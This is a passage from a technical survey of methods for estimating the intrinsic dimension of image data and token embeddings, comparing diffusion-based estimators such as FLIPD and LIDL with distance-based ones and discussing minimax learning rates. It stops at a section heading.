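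The normal-bundle estimate was close to the true dimension in tests on data of known dimension. For a 50-dimensional sphere in a 100-dimensional space, it was 51, while the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 34 to 36. For artificial images of soft blobs with the dimension set to 100, it was 98, while Levina–Bickel gave 35 to 40 and local PCA gave 18.

On MNIST the method estimated a dimension of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, with the other eight digits in between. Levina–Bickel gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset. Stanczuk and colleagues checked the result with autoencoders, whose reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a width of 14 but had nearly levelled off at 152.

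Each digit's figure is the highest estimate among several images of that digit, because curvature and uneven density can make tangent directions look like normal directions, which lowers the estimate. A typical image of a 9 would therefore get a lower estimate than the figure given for 9s.

The largest drop between singular values can also come in the wrong place. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, a few singular values were sometimes far larger than the rest, so the method counted only those directions as normal and returned almost the ambient dimension. It gave an estimate of 800 for 200-dimensional data in 800 dimensions. A different rule for choosing the cutoff lowered the estimate to 207.

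The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. A single estimate for a 784-pixel MNIST image takes 3,136 runs of the network, and the time for the decomposition grows roughly as the cube of D.

### LIDL

Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022) introduced LIDL, which uses the density instead of the score. Adding noise spreads probability away from the manifold, and the density on the manifold falls faster when there are more normal directions. For example, if points are distributed uniformly on a square in the plane, doubling a small amount of noise leaves the density at the square's centre almost unchanged. If they are distributed uniformly on a line segment, the density at its centre halves, and if they all lie at a single point, the density there falls to a quarter.

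In general, doubling the noise divides the density by about 2^(D−d). Tempczyk and colleagues prove that for a point x on a smooth manifold and small σ,

log p_σ(x) = (d − D) log σ + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as σ goes to zero. The method follows directly:

1. Choose several noise levels and add noise of each level to a copy of the dataset.
2. Train a separate density model, such as a normalizing flow, on each noisy copy.
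3. Evaluate the log density of x under every model and fit a straight line to these values against log σ.
4. Add D to the slope of the line.

A constant error in the log densities does not affect the estimate, which depends only on the slope. Training the models takes a lot of compute, but once trained they can be used to estimate the dimension at any number of points.

Tempczyk and colleagues compared LIDL with older estimators on samples of 10,000 points. For a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the Levina–Bickel estimate was about 180 and the TwoNN estimate about 140. LIDL gave about 1,110 with one kind of normalizing flow and 1,300 with another. LIDL's errors were much smaller, but they depended on the kind of flow.

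The user sets the scale at which d holds by choosing the noise level σ. Tempczyk and colleagues recommend a σ at least ten times the standard deviation of any measurement noise to be ignored. At ten times, by the formula for the flat case, each noisy direction adds 1/101 to the estimate at the centre. But if all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image are noisy, these contributions add up to about 30.

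Too much noise hides real variation. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, LIDL with σ above 0.1 assigned dimension 0 to a cluster of dark garments. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the differences between these pictures were evidently smaller than the noise.

### FLIPD

LIDL trains a model for every noise level, whereas a single diffusion model already covers them all. Kamkari and colleagues use this in FLIPD, which computes the slope directly from the score at one noise level. They rely on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates. For noise that is simply added to the data, it reads

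∂p_σ/∂σ = σ Δp_σ,

where Δ sums the second derivatives over all D coordinates. Multiplying both sides by σ/p_σ turns the left side into the slope that LIDL estimates. The right side becomes σ² Δp_σ/p_σ, which can be rewritten in terms of the score s. The result is

FLIPD(x) = D + σ² ( tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖² ).

The trace, tr ∇s, adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. At the centre of the flat example, the score is zero and the trace is −Σ 1/(λ_i + σ²), so the formula gives the same soft count as before.

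Computing the trace exactly takes D passes through the network. A standard shortcut is to multiply the matrix ∇s on both sides by a random vector whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the trace on average. Kamkari and colleagues used 50 random vectors for small images. One estimate for a CIFAR-10 image took 0.13 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for the normal-bundle estimator.

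Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD converges to d as the noise vanishes, but their proof covers only flat manifolds. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extends the proof to smooth curved manifolds and to unions of manifolds separated by a minimum distance. Both proofs assume a perfectly learned score. The paper also shows that if the noise is uniform within a ball instead of Gaussian, the limit is the pointwise dimension, which nearest-neighbour methods also estimate. So when those methods disagree with FLIPD, the cause must be the scale, the finite sample or errors in the model, not a different definition of dimension.

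Kamkari and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial data, drawing a million points from each distribution. On a mixture of 10-, 30- and 90-dimensional pieces in a 100-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 1.3, compared with 8.5 for LIDL and 20 for local PCA. FLIPD ranked the points correctly by dimension in every mixture they tried.

The actual values were less reliable in higher-dimensional spaces. For a flat 100-dimensional distribution in 1,000 dimensions, FLIPD's estimates averaged 136, while local PCA's estimate was 100. Local PCA has an advantage on flat data, but since FLIPD was 36% too high in this simple case, it could be at least as far off on images.

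### FLIPD on images

Kamkari and colleagues choose a noise level automatically by computing FLIPD at 50 levels and using an algorithm to look for a knee, the point where the curve bends most sharply before levelling off. They first used fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and got average estimates at the knees of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST. With their noise schedule, these estimates correspond to a σ of about a third of the pixels' standard deviation.

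FLIPD's average for MNIST is about ten times the Levina–Bickel estimate, and Kamkari and colleagues attribute the gap to distance-based methods underestimating high dimensions. FLIPD's average lies within the normal-bundle range of 66 to 152, but the two methods agree less well than this suggests, because Stanczuk and colleagues' ten figures are maxima and still average only 119, less than FLIPD's average over ordinary images.

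The automatic choice failed when Kamkari and colleagues switched to U-Nets, the convolutional networks that image diffusion models normally use. The curves had either no knee or a knee at a negative dimension. This surprised them because the U-Nets produced much better images than the fully connected networks. They suspect that convolutional layers are good at removing noise from fine detail but less accurate for broad patterns, but they did not test this.

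A negative FLIPD estimate can only come from an error in the learned score. In *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026) show that with the exact score, FLIPD equals an average of squared distances divided by σ², which is never below zero. A small relative error can make the estimate negative. For an estimate of 100 on a CIFAR-10 image, the score terms in the formula must cancel 2,972 of the 3,072 dimensions. If they are 4% too large, the estimate drops to about −19. A model doesn't seem to need this accuracy to generate convincing images.

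For U-Nets, Kamkari and colleagues therefore set the noise level by hand and used FLIPD only to compare images with one another. For 4,096 images from each of four datasets, they computed the rank correlation between the FLIPD estimate and each image's PNG file size. PNG compression is lossless, so more detailed images make larger files. A correlation of 1 would mean both measures rank the images identically.

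| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD (U-Net) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Normal-bundle (U-Net) | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

FLIPD evidently tracks some kind of visual complexity, and more consistently than the other two. But its correlation with PNG size would be the same if every estimate were three times too high, so the correlation doesn't support any particular value of d. PNG size also rises with sensor noise and fine texture, which an estimate at a useful scale should ignore.

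FLIPD is fast enough for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that compresses a picture of 786,432 values into a latent vector of 16,384 and runs the diffusion on that vector. Kamkari and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the compression loses nothing important, so that the set of latent vectors has the same dimension as the set of pictures. They ranked 1,600 pictures by FLIPD, using a single random vector to estimate each trace. This took 0.2 seconds per picture, whereas building the normal-bundle matrix would have taken 2.5 hours per picture. The ranking ran from simple pictures to crowded ones. They tried four noise levels and kept the one whose ranking seemed to best reflect the pictures' content, so this result too is evidence about how the pictures rank, not about the value of d.

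*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) presents a newer method intended to make the choice of scale easier to check. It uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log density. In the flat example these are −1/(λ_i + σ²), so normal directions have large negative eigenvalues. A filter suppresses these and counts the rest, and a plot shows whether the filter's cutoff falls in a gap between the two groups. The paper reports accurate estimates in high dimensions where earlier diffusion-based methods degrade. It also notes that the estimates depend on the quality of the learned score, and that good samples and a converged training loss may not guarantee correct eigenvalues.

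### Errors that a perfect model would not remove

Even an exact density gives a biased estimate when the noise is not vanishingly small. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, calculate this bias for LIDL and FLIPD, which estimate the same quantity when the model is perfect. On a flat manifold, the result is

estimate = d + σ² Δψ_σ(x) / ψ_σ(x),

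where ψ_σ is the density along the manifold after blurring. The second term is zero if the density is uniform and the manifold has no edges. Otherwise it depends on where x lies:

- **Away from the centre of a Gaussian.** The estimate is too low at the centre and too high in the tails. In one of their examples, the data have three coordinates with standard deviations of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001. For a point two standard deviations out along the thinnest axis, the formula gives 3.5 when σ equals that axis's spread, although the space has only three dimensions.
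- **Near an edge.** For data spread uniformly along a line segment, the estimate falls to about 0.7 near each end. Reducing the noise makes the affected stretch shorter, but the dip stays just as deep.
- **Between parallel sheets.** For two parallel lines a distance of 1 apart, the estimate is close to 1 at small noise, rises to about 1.56 when σ is about 0.6, and returns to 1 once the noise blurs the two lines into one.
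- **At a crossing.** Where two manifolds of different dimensions meet, the estimate lies between the two dimensions. It approaches the smaller one as the noise vanishes, because the density on the lower-dimensional piece grows faster.

Reducing the noise would in theory remove most of these errors. But according to the 2025 analysis, making the noise much smaller than the spacing between data points is not useful, and training adds random errors that hide very small changes in density. The formulas cover only flat manifolds, and curvature adds further bias.

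### How many examples FLIPD needs

Seo and colleagues work out how FLIPD's accuracy depends on the number of examples, n. They assume a smooth d-dimensional manifold with a lower bound on its reach and a density that has about α derivatives along it, with α above 2. With unlimited data, the estimate at noise level σ then differs from d by at most a constant times σ². With n examples there is also a sampling error, and its expected square is of order

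1 / (nσ^d).

The quantity nσ^d is roughly the number of examples within distance σ of a point. This is a minimax rate, meaning no method can improve on it for every distribution of this kind. It holds for noise levels down to about n^(−1/(2α+d)), where the squared error is of order n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With α = 3, ten times as many examples cut that error by about half if d = 13, but by only about 10% if d = 130.

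The estimator that achieves this rate needs no neural network. Seo and colleagues solve the diffusion model's training problem exactly for a finite dataset and a single noise level, with no restriction on the form of the score. FLIPD then becomes

Σ w_j ‖X_j − x‖² / (σ² Σ w_j), with w_j = exp(−‖X_j − x‖² / 2σ²),

where X_j is the j-th training example. This is a distance-based estimator, with weights that fade smoothly instead of a fixed number of neighbours. At a training example it drops to 0 as the noise vanishes, because the example's own weight dominates, and a loss of estimated dimension can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

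A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly would contain no information about d beyond the distances between examples. If trained networks do better than nearest-neighbour methods, it is because they fit the training set imperfectly and fill the gaps between examples in a way that suits the data. Stanczuk and colleagues also credit their results in high dimensions to the built-in tendencies of the network architecture. The minimax theorem does not cover trained networks, so it offers no guarantee for estimates such as 130 for MNIST. With MNIST's 60,000 images and d = 130, σ would have to be about 0.92 times the manifold's own size, ignoring constants, for the perfectly fitted model to have even one example within distance σ. At d = 13, 0.43 times would be enough.

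## Checks on the estimates and on the manifold assumption

The true dimension of MNIST or ImageNet is unknown, so the most direct check on an estimator is to run it on data whose dimension the experimenter controls. Pope and colleagues did this with BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random inputs into a 128-by-128-pixel picture. They fixed most of the inputs at zero, drew the rest at random and generated 10,000 pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog. The number of inputs drawn at random is an upper limit on d, because the generator is a chain of linear maps, shifts and ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero), none of which can raise the dimension. The true d may be lower, for example if two inputs have the same effect on the picture.

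These are the Levina–Bickel estimates for different neighbourhood sizes k:

| Free inputs | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Up to 16 inputs, the estimates at k = 5 are close to the number of inputs. Beyond that they are lower, and doubling the inputs from 64 to 128 makes no difference. Either the estimator cannot detect more than about 30 dimensions with 10,000 pictures, or BigGAN's basenjis vary in only about 30 ways. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the number of inputs is only an upper limit on the pictures' dimension. Pope and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for pictures of coffee, where the estimate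 stayed below 10 with ten free inputs at every k they tried.

The close agreement for small numbers of inputs is also less reassuring than it looks. With eight free inputs, d cannot exceed 8, yet the estimate at k = 20 is 11.8. As noted earlier, the published figures appear to include an unnecessary factor of (k − 2)/(k − 1). Without it, the estimate for eight inputs would be between 12 and 13 at every k in the table, and the estimate for 16 inputs would be 20 or 21. If so, the match at k = 5 is good only because the unnecessary factor offsets an overestimate.

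Pope and colleagues also added random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10, whose clean images have an estimated dimension of 21 at k = 5. The noise varied independently in a fixed number of dimensions, so the noisy dataset must have at least that many. At k = 5, the estimate was 28 with 256 noise dimensions, 78 with 1,024, and 197 with 2,560. At k = 3, the estimate with 2,560 noise dimensions was 136. These last two estimates are about 13 and 19 times lower than 2,560. Pope and colleagues had expected underestimates because the ordinary differences between photographs may still outweigh the noise, and they also attribute the underestimates to a shortage of samples.

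The noise test shows that the estimator has no fixed ceiling near 30, so such a limit doesn't explain its estimate of 21 for clean CIFAR-10 images. But adding 256 dimensions raised the estimate by only 7, so the images could also vary in hundreds of weaker ways that the estimate misses.

### Why estimates fall short in high dimensions

Distance-based estimators need points with close neighbours, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart unless the sample is enormous. Suppose n points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube of width 1. Each point occupies about 1/n of the volume, a cube with sides of length n^(−1/d), so its nearest neighbours are roughly that far away. For MNIST's 60,000 images, this distance is 0.43 if d = 13 and 0.92 if d = 130. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10¹³ images in the first case and 10¹³⁰ in the second.

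The volume law holds only for small balls. A ball with a radius of 0.92 extends far beyond the cube, where there are no points. The number of points inside it therefore grows more slowly than r^d, and the estimate is too low.

Binnie and colleagues describe how quickly this edge effect can grow. In a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is r^d. A quarter of the points lie within 0.9 of the centre if d = 13, but only about one in a million if d = 130, so nearly every point is close to the edge. The effect depends on the shape, however, so they warn against assuming that estimates are always too low. In the product of a sphere and a line segment, the share of points near the edge is the same in every dimension. On sets of rotation matrices, which have no edge, they often found overestimates. Estimators such as DANCo, which use simulated data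 to correct for an expected underestimate, can therefore increase the error on data unlike those simulations.

### The two figures for MNIST

The Levina–Bickel estimate for MNIST is about 13, whereas the FLIPD average is about 130. Kamkari and colleagues attribute the gap to underestimation by distance-based methods, but this is probably only part of the explanation. For the artificial blob images described earlier, which have 100 dimensions, the Levina–Bickel estimator returned 35 to 40. If handwritten digits varied about equally in 130 directions, we would expect a similar estimate for MNIST rather than 13.

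The two methods also measure at different scales. With an exact score, FLIPD is an average squared distance divided by σ², so an estimate of 130 means that the possible images around a digit are typically about 11σ away (√130 ≈ 11). Kamkari and colleagues used a noise level σ of about a third of the pixels' standard deviation, which makes this distance about 4 pixel standard deviations. Two unrelated images with 784 pixels are about √(2 × 784), or 40, pixel standard deviations apart, so FLIPD describes variation at roughly a tenth of the distance between unrelated digits. If d = 13, the nearest neighbours used by the Levina–Bickel estimator are much farther away, at nearly half the width of the data.

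Both figures can therefore be roughly right. About 13 kinds of change would be large enough to matter at the distance between neighbouring digits, and many smaller ones, such as a slight wobble in one part of a stroke, would matter only at a tenth of that distance. The earlier autoencoder test is consistent with this, since the reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a width of 14. But the figure of 130 is less certain. Very few pairs of training images are that close together, so the estimate depends on how the network interpolates between them. FLIPD also returned 136 for a flat test distribution with 100 dimensions.

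### Curved test manifolds

Most tests on data of known dimension use spheres, cubes and other simple shapes. Binnie and colleagues compared 13 estimators on a standard collection of such datasets, with dimensions from 1 to 70 and samples of 625 to 5,000 points. Most estimators performed well up to about six dimensions and poorly above that. None was satisfactory on curved or unevenly sampled data with more than six dimensions, and every estimate for a whole image dataset in the previous sections is above six. The accuracy of most estimators improved only slowly as the sample size increased over this range.

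Local PCA did very well in this comparison, but only because Binnie and colleagues could adjust its settings using the known dimension. With the settings fixed, eight published rules for deciding which eigenvalues count as large gave estimates between 1 and 55 for the same 70-dimensional cube. The settings can't be adjusted this way for photographs, because their true dimension is unknown.

Das, Iosue and Albert (2025), in *HomID*, built harder tests from shapes whose dimension follows from geometry. One is the set of all planes of a given dimension through the origin of a larger space. Some rotation carries each point of this set to any other, so every place on it looks the same, as on a sphere. Unlike a sphere, however, it bends more in some directions than in others. The tests cover five families of such shapes, with up to 10,000 points each. These are the average errors, as a share of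 the true dimension:

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| TwoNN | 12% |
| Local PCA | 12% |
| Levina–Bickel | 19% |
| ABID (angles between neighbours) | 21% |
| Correlation dimension | 75% |
| DANCo | 122% |

DANCo's average is so high because of a single family, on which it was off by a factor of more than six. On the other four, its error was between 13% and 19%. On nearly every family, the estimators did worse than on spheres with the same intrinsic and ambient dimensions. Das and colleagues suspect that the uneven bending is the cause, since stretching a sphere unevenly also made the estimates worse, but they do not claim to have proved it.

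Errors of 12% or 19% are small compared with the disagreements over real images. A bigger concern for users is that an estimator's accuracy on one kind of data doesn't carry over to another. DANCo's published figures matched expectations best for the faces, digits and spoken letters described earlier, where local PCA did badly, but here local PCA did better than DANCo. The correlation dimension was accurate on Binnie and colleagues' rotation matrices, which are closely related to Das and colleagues' shapes, although the settings differed.

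### Estimates that rise where dimension cannot

An estimator with a consistent bias might still be acceptable, because a larger estimate would still mean a larger d. Schulte and Rügamer tested this idea on the internal representations of neural networks, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They proved that d cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Ordinary linear, convolutional, pooling and normalisation layers have this property.

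The proof uses the pointwise dimension. The layer maps every point within distance r/L of an input x to within distance r of its output f(x). The ball of radius r/L around x has probability of about r^d times a constant, so the ball of radius r around f(x) has at least that much. As r shrinks, the probability near f(x) therefore cannot fall faster than r^d, and the dimension there is at most d. The argument also works for a union of manifolds, because it applies to each point separately.

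However, Schulte and Rügamer found that the TwoNN estimate rises over the early layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier, even when they measured each class of ImageNet images separately. They found the same early rise in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 passages of text and representing each passage by the model's activations at its last position. If the estimates rise while the true dimension stays the same or falls, the error in the estimates cannot be a consistent bias.

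The estimates rise in the early layers of the language models because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, their ratio is 1.2, and a TwoNN estimate from that point alone would be 1/log 1.2, or about 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.03 and raises the estimate to about 30. Schulte and Rügamer rule out the number of coordinates as the cause, because it is 4,096 in every layer. They find that the estimates closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, and suggest interpreting the estimates as a measure of that evenness.

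However, their theorem concerns the limit of vanishing distances, and the dimension at a fixed scale can rise. In the ten-axis Gaussian from the previous section, three axes have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the soft count of dimensions is 7 at a noise level of 0.1. Multiplying these three axes by 100 is a Lipschitz map that raises the count to nearly 10, although the strict dimension stays at 10. A layer that amplifies faint differences between images could raise the estimate in the same way without adding a dimension. The estimates may therefore still describe something real about the representation at the distance between neighbours, but comparing them across layers does not show how the strict d changes.

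### Testing for a manifold

Every estimator returns a number, even for data that lie nowhere near a manifold. A test of the manifold hypothesis needs a lower bound on the manifold's reach, because any finite dataset would pass without one.

In 2016, Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan published a test of the manifold assumption that gives a correct answer with a probability the user can set as high as desired. The user also chooses a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and a tolerance for the average squared distance between the data and the manifold. The algorithm draws independent samples and reports either that some manifold meets these limits after they are loosened by a constant factor, or that no manifold meets them after they are tightened by a constant factor. Both answers are correct if some manifold meets the loosened limits but none meets the tightened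 ones, and the algorithm may then return either.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that the 2016 paper doesn't give the values of some key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice. The user must also decide which reach to allow, and the reach of an unknown manifold is hard to estimate from samples. A negative answer would rule out only manifolds within the chosen limits, so someone who believes in the hypothesis could always propose a more sharply bent manifold.

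### Separate manifolds for separate classes

Evidence on real images is less formal. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that images lie on a union of manifolds. A handwritten 2 can change gradually into any other 2, but on the way to an 8 it would probably pass through shapes that are neither digit.

Brown and colleagues first looked for gaps between the classes. A GAN or VAE generator is continuous and starts from noise without gaps, so its outputs cannot have gaps. If the real images fall into separate pieces, a single generator must also produce some images between the pieces, which a separate generator for each piece need not do. They therefore trained one model per class, using the same total computation as for one model of the whole dataset. As a control, they also divided the images into random groups and trained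 one model per group. The models were Wasserstein autoencoders, a relative of the VAE. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare generated and real images using the features of an image-recognition network, and lower scores are better.

| Dataset | One model | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
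| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Separate models for each class did best on three of the five datasets. On SVHN the random groups did better, although the scores varied considerably between runs. When Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with VAEs, the class models did best on SVHN too. The class models did worse on CIFAR-100 with both kinds of model, which Brown and colleagues attributed to the dataset having only 500 training images per class. In a further comparison with a two-stage model, dividing CIFAR-100 by class did help.

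Brown and colleagues call gaps between the classes the simplest explanation. Another possible explanation is that a single class is less varied than the whole dataset, which could make it easier to learn even if it touched the others. The random groups don't test for this, because each is as varied as the whole dataset. The results fit separate manifolds well, but they would also fit classes joined by narrow bridges that contain few images. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected.

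The evidence that dimension differs between classes is stronger. Brown and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to each class of six datasets and found a wide range of estimates in every dataset except SVHN. To check whether this was random error, they repeated the estimates on random subsets of each class, usually with 1,000 images. Except in SVHN, the estimates differed much more between classes than between subsets of the same class. SVHN may be different because its digits come from photographs of house numbers, whose colour, lighting and background can vary in the same ways whatever the digit.

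A single estimate can be misleading when parts of a dataset have different dimensions. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all 120 inputs of a BigGAN model and another 64,000 with just one free input. The estimates were 22 for the first group and 3 for the second, although one free input can produce at most one dimension. The estimate for both groups together was 5, as averaging reciprocals predicts, since the mean of 1/22 and 1/3 is about 1/5.3. The low-dimensional half dominates this average, so CIFAR-10, with an estimate of 26, may contain classes or individual images with a much higher d.

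### Token embeddings

A statistical test does reject the manifold hypothesis for the token embeddings of language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table learned in training. In GPT-2 this table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Robinson and colleagues treated each row as a point in space and tested whether the neighbourhood around it looks like part of a manifold.

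The test is based on the volume law. For each token, it counts the other tokens within distance r and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold with a sufficiently large reach, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The test takes this as its null hypothesis and rejects it, at a significance level of 0.001, when the slope changes at some distance by more than chance would explain.

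A second, more lenient null hypothesis is that the data lie on what Robinson and colleagues call a fibre bundle. A rope, for example, is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from afar, so its slope drops from 3 to 1 as r grows. The slope on a fibre bundle can fall as r grows but never rise, so the test rejects this hypothesis only if the slope rises. They run this test once at small radii and once at large radii.

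| Model | Tokens | Coordinates | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (small / large r) | Median dimension (small / large r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 4,096 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand. At least some of these rejections are very unlikely to be chance, because the smallest p-value for each model is below one in a million, and Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for the number of tests. Without such a correction, a test at a significance level of 0.001 would reject about one token in a thousand by chance.

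A single genuine rejection refutes the strict hypothesis that all the embeddings lie on one manifold with the assumed reach. It is much weaker evidence against the looser hypothesis that they lie near one, because small variation in many directions around a manifold also produces a slope that falls with distance. The fibre-bundle test accounts for this variation, and rejects at most 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Even these tokens could lie on a manifold that curves more sharply than the test allows, since Robinson and colleagues set the minimum reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A sudden change in token density could also bend the line.

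The estimated dimensions are at least as informative as the rejections. At large radii, the median estimates are between 5 and 14, far below the number of coordinates. At small radii, the median is about half the number of coordinates for GPT-2 and equal to it for Llemma. A paper that reported only one scale could conclude that the same table is very low-dimensional or that it has no low-dimensional structure.

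These results do not show whether text has a low intrinsic dimension. The embedding table holds one fixed, learned vector per token, with no sentences or record of which tokens follow one another. Llemma and Mistral use the same tokens, yet their results differ considerably, which suggests that the irregularities depend at least partly on how each model was trained. Some irregularities do seem to reflect language, since the tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test include words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "monitor" and "affect".

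Robinson and colleagues also prove that if a transformer, the type of network behind these models, meets certain conditions on its size, irregularities in the table carry over to its output for almost every possible setting of its weights. Training might still produce one of the exceptions. The researchers infer that prompts containing the irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they leave the experiments to future work.

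As with digital images, the strict definition of d isn't useful for text. Schulte and Rügamer point out that there are only finitely many token sequences of limited length, so their embeddings and their representations at every later layer have dimension 0.

### Which claims hold up

The claim that d is far below D still holds for image datasets at the distances between neighbouring images. In Pope and colleagues' noise test, the worst error at k = 5 was an underestimate by a factor of 14, which occurred with 1,536 noise dimensions. If the ImageNet estimate of 38 were too low by the same factor, the true value would be about 530, or 0.4% of the 150,528 pixel values. The claim eventually fails at smaller distances, because sensor noise makes every pixel vary.

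Schulte and Rügamer note that researchers often treat distance-based estimates as lower bounds on d. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for high-dimensional data, but it has exceptions, including the rotation matrices and the BigGAN pictures with eight free inputs.

Rankings are more reliable than individual values if the estimator, sample size and way of recording the data stay the same. The estimates rose with the number of noise dimensions in CIFAR-10 and with the number of BigGAN inputs up to 64. Pope and colleagues also applied zero to four kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling, to images of printed characters. The estimates at k = 5 rose with each added kind, from 3.2 to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4. Rankings from different estimators can contradict each other; TwoNN, for example, placed handwritten digits above colour photographs. Rankings of a network's layers can also contradict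 the theorem on Lipschitz maps.

No single estimate of the intrinsic dimension d of a real image dataset is accurate enough to predict how many examples a model needs, because that number can grow exponentially with d.

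## How fast any method can learn low-dimensional data

Some limits on learning apply to every model, because n examples contain limited information about the distribution they were drawn from. If error is measured by the Wasserstein distance W₁, a natural benchmark is the empirical distribution, whose error falls as n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is greater than 2. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) traces research on such rates back to a 1969 paper by Dudley.

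### The error of the empirical distribution

Weed and Bach prove the n^(−1/d) rate with a covering argument. They divide the manifold into about ε^(−d) cells of width ε. If a cell has probability q, the share of the n examples that land in it typically differs from q by about √(q/n). Over N cells, these differences add up to at most about √(N/n). With 10,000 examples and 100 equally likely cells, each cell gets 1% of the examples, give or take 0.1 percentage points, so the differences add up to about 10 percentage points.

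To turn the true distribution into the empirical one, first move probability between large cells until each has the right total. Then cut every cell into cells a third as wide and move probability only within the larger cell. Each round corrects finer details over shorter distances. At cell width ε, the discrepancy is about ε^(−d/2)/√n and the distance is at most about 3ε, so the round costs about

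3 ε^(1 − d/2) / √n.

If d is greater than 2, the exponent of ε is negative, so each round adds more to the error than the one before, and the last round dominates. The process can stop once there are as many cells as examples, at ε = n^(−1/d), because anything still out of place is already in the right cell. The total error is then of order n^(−1/d). For d = 1, the coarsest round dominates and the error falls as n^(−1/2). For d = 2, all rounds contribute equally, which adds a logarithmic factor.

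No other set of n points can do much better, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. For a small enough constant c, balls of radius c · n^(−1/d) around the points together contain less than half of the probability, so the rest must move at least that far to reach one of the points. Up to a constant factor, n random examples are therefore as good as n ideal ones, which Weed and Bach call "rather surprising".

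### The limit for any method

A generative model can also spread probability between the training examples, so the limit for models in general needs a different argument. Suppose the density can vary, however abruptly, between half and one and a half times its average. We divide the manifold into n equally likely cells, each about n^(−1/d) wide, and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether its left or right half gets three quarters of the cell's probability.

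About 37% of the cells will contain none of the n examples, so the data contain no information about the coin flips there. In each of these cells, any method misplaces on average at least a quarter of the cell's probability, by a distance comparable to the cell's width. The total error is therefore at least a constant times n^(−1/d). This is a packing argument, because it packs as many undetectable changes into the manifold as will fit.

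*Measure estimation on manifolds* (Divol, 2021) proves this lower bound for d ≥ 3 and densities bounded above and below by fixed positive constants. The bound holds even if the manifold is known exactly. Since the empirical distribution attains it, n^(−1/d) is the minimax rate for such densities.

Under some other measures of error, no method can make even this slow progress. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two distributions on slightly different manifolds can have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, and no method can locate an unknown manifold exactly from finitely many examples. Divol proves that the worst-case error does not approach zero as n grows, whether it is measured by total variation distance or by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

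### Faster rates for smooth densities

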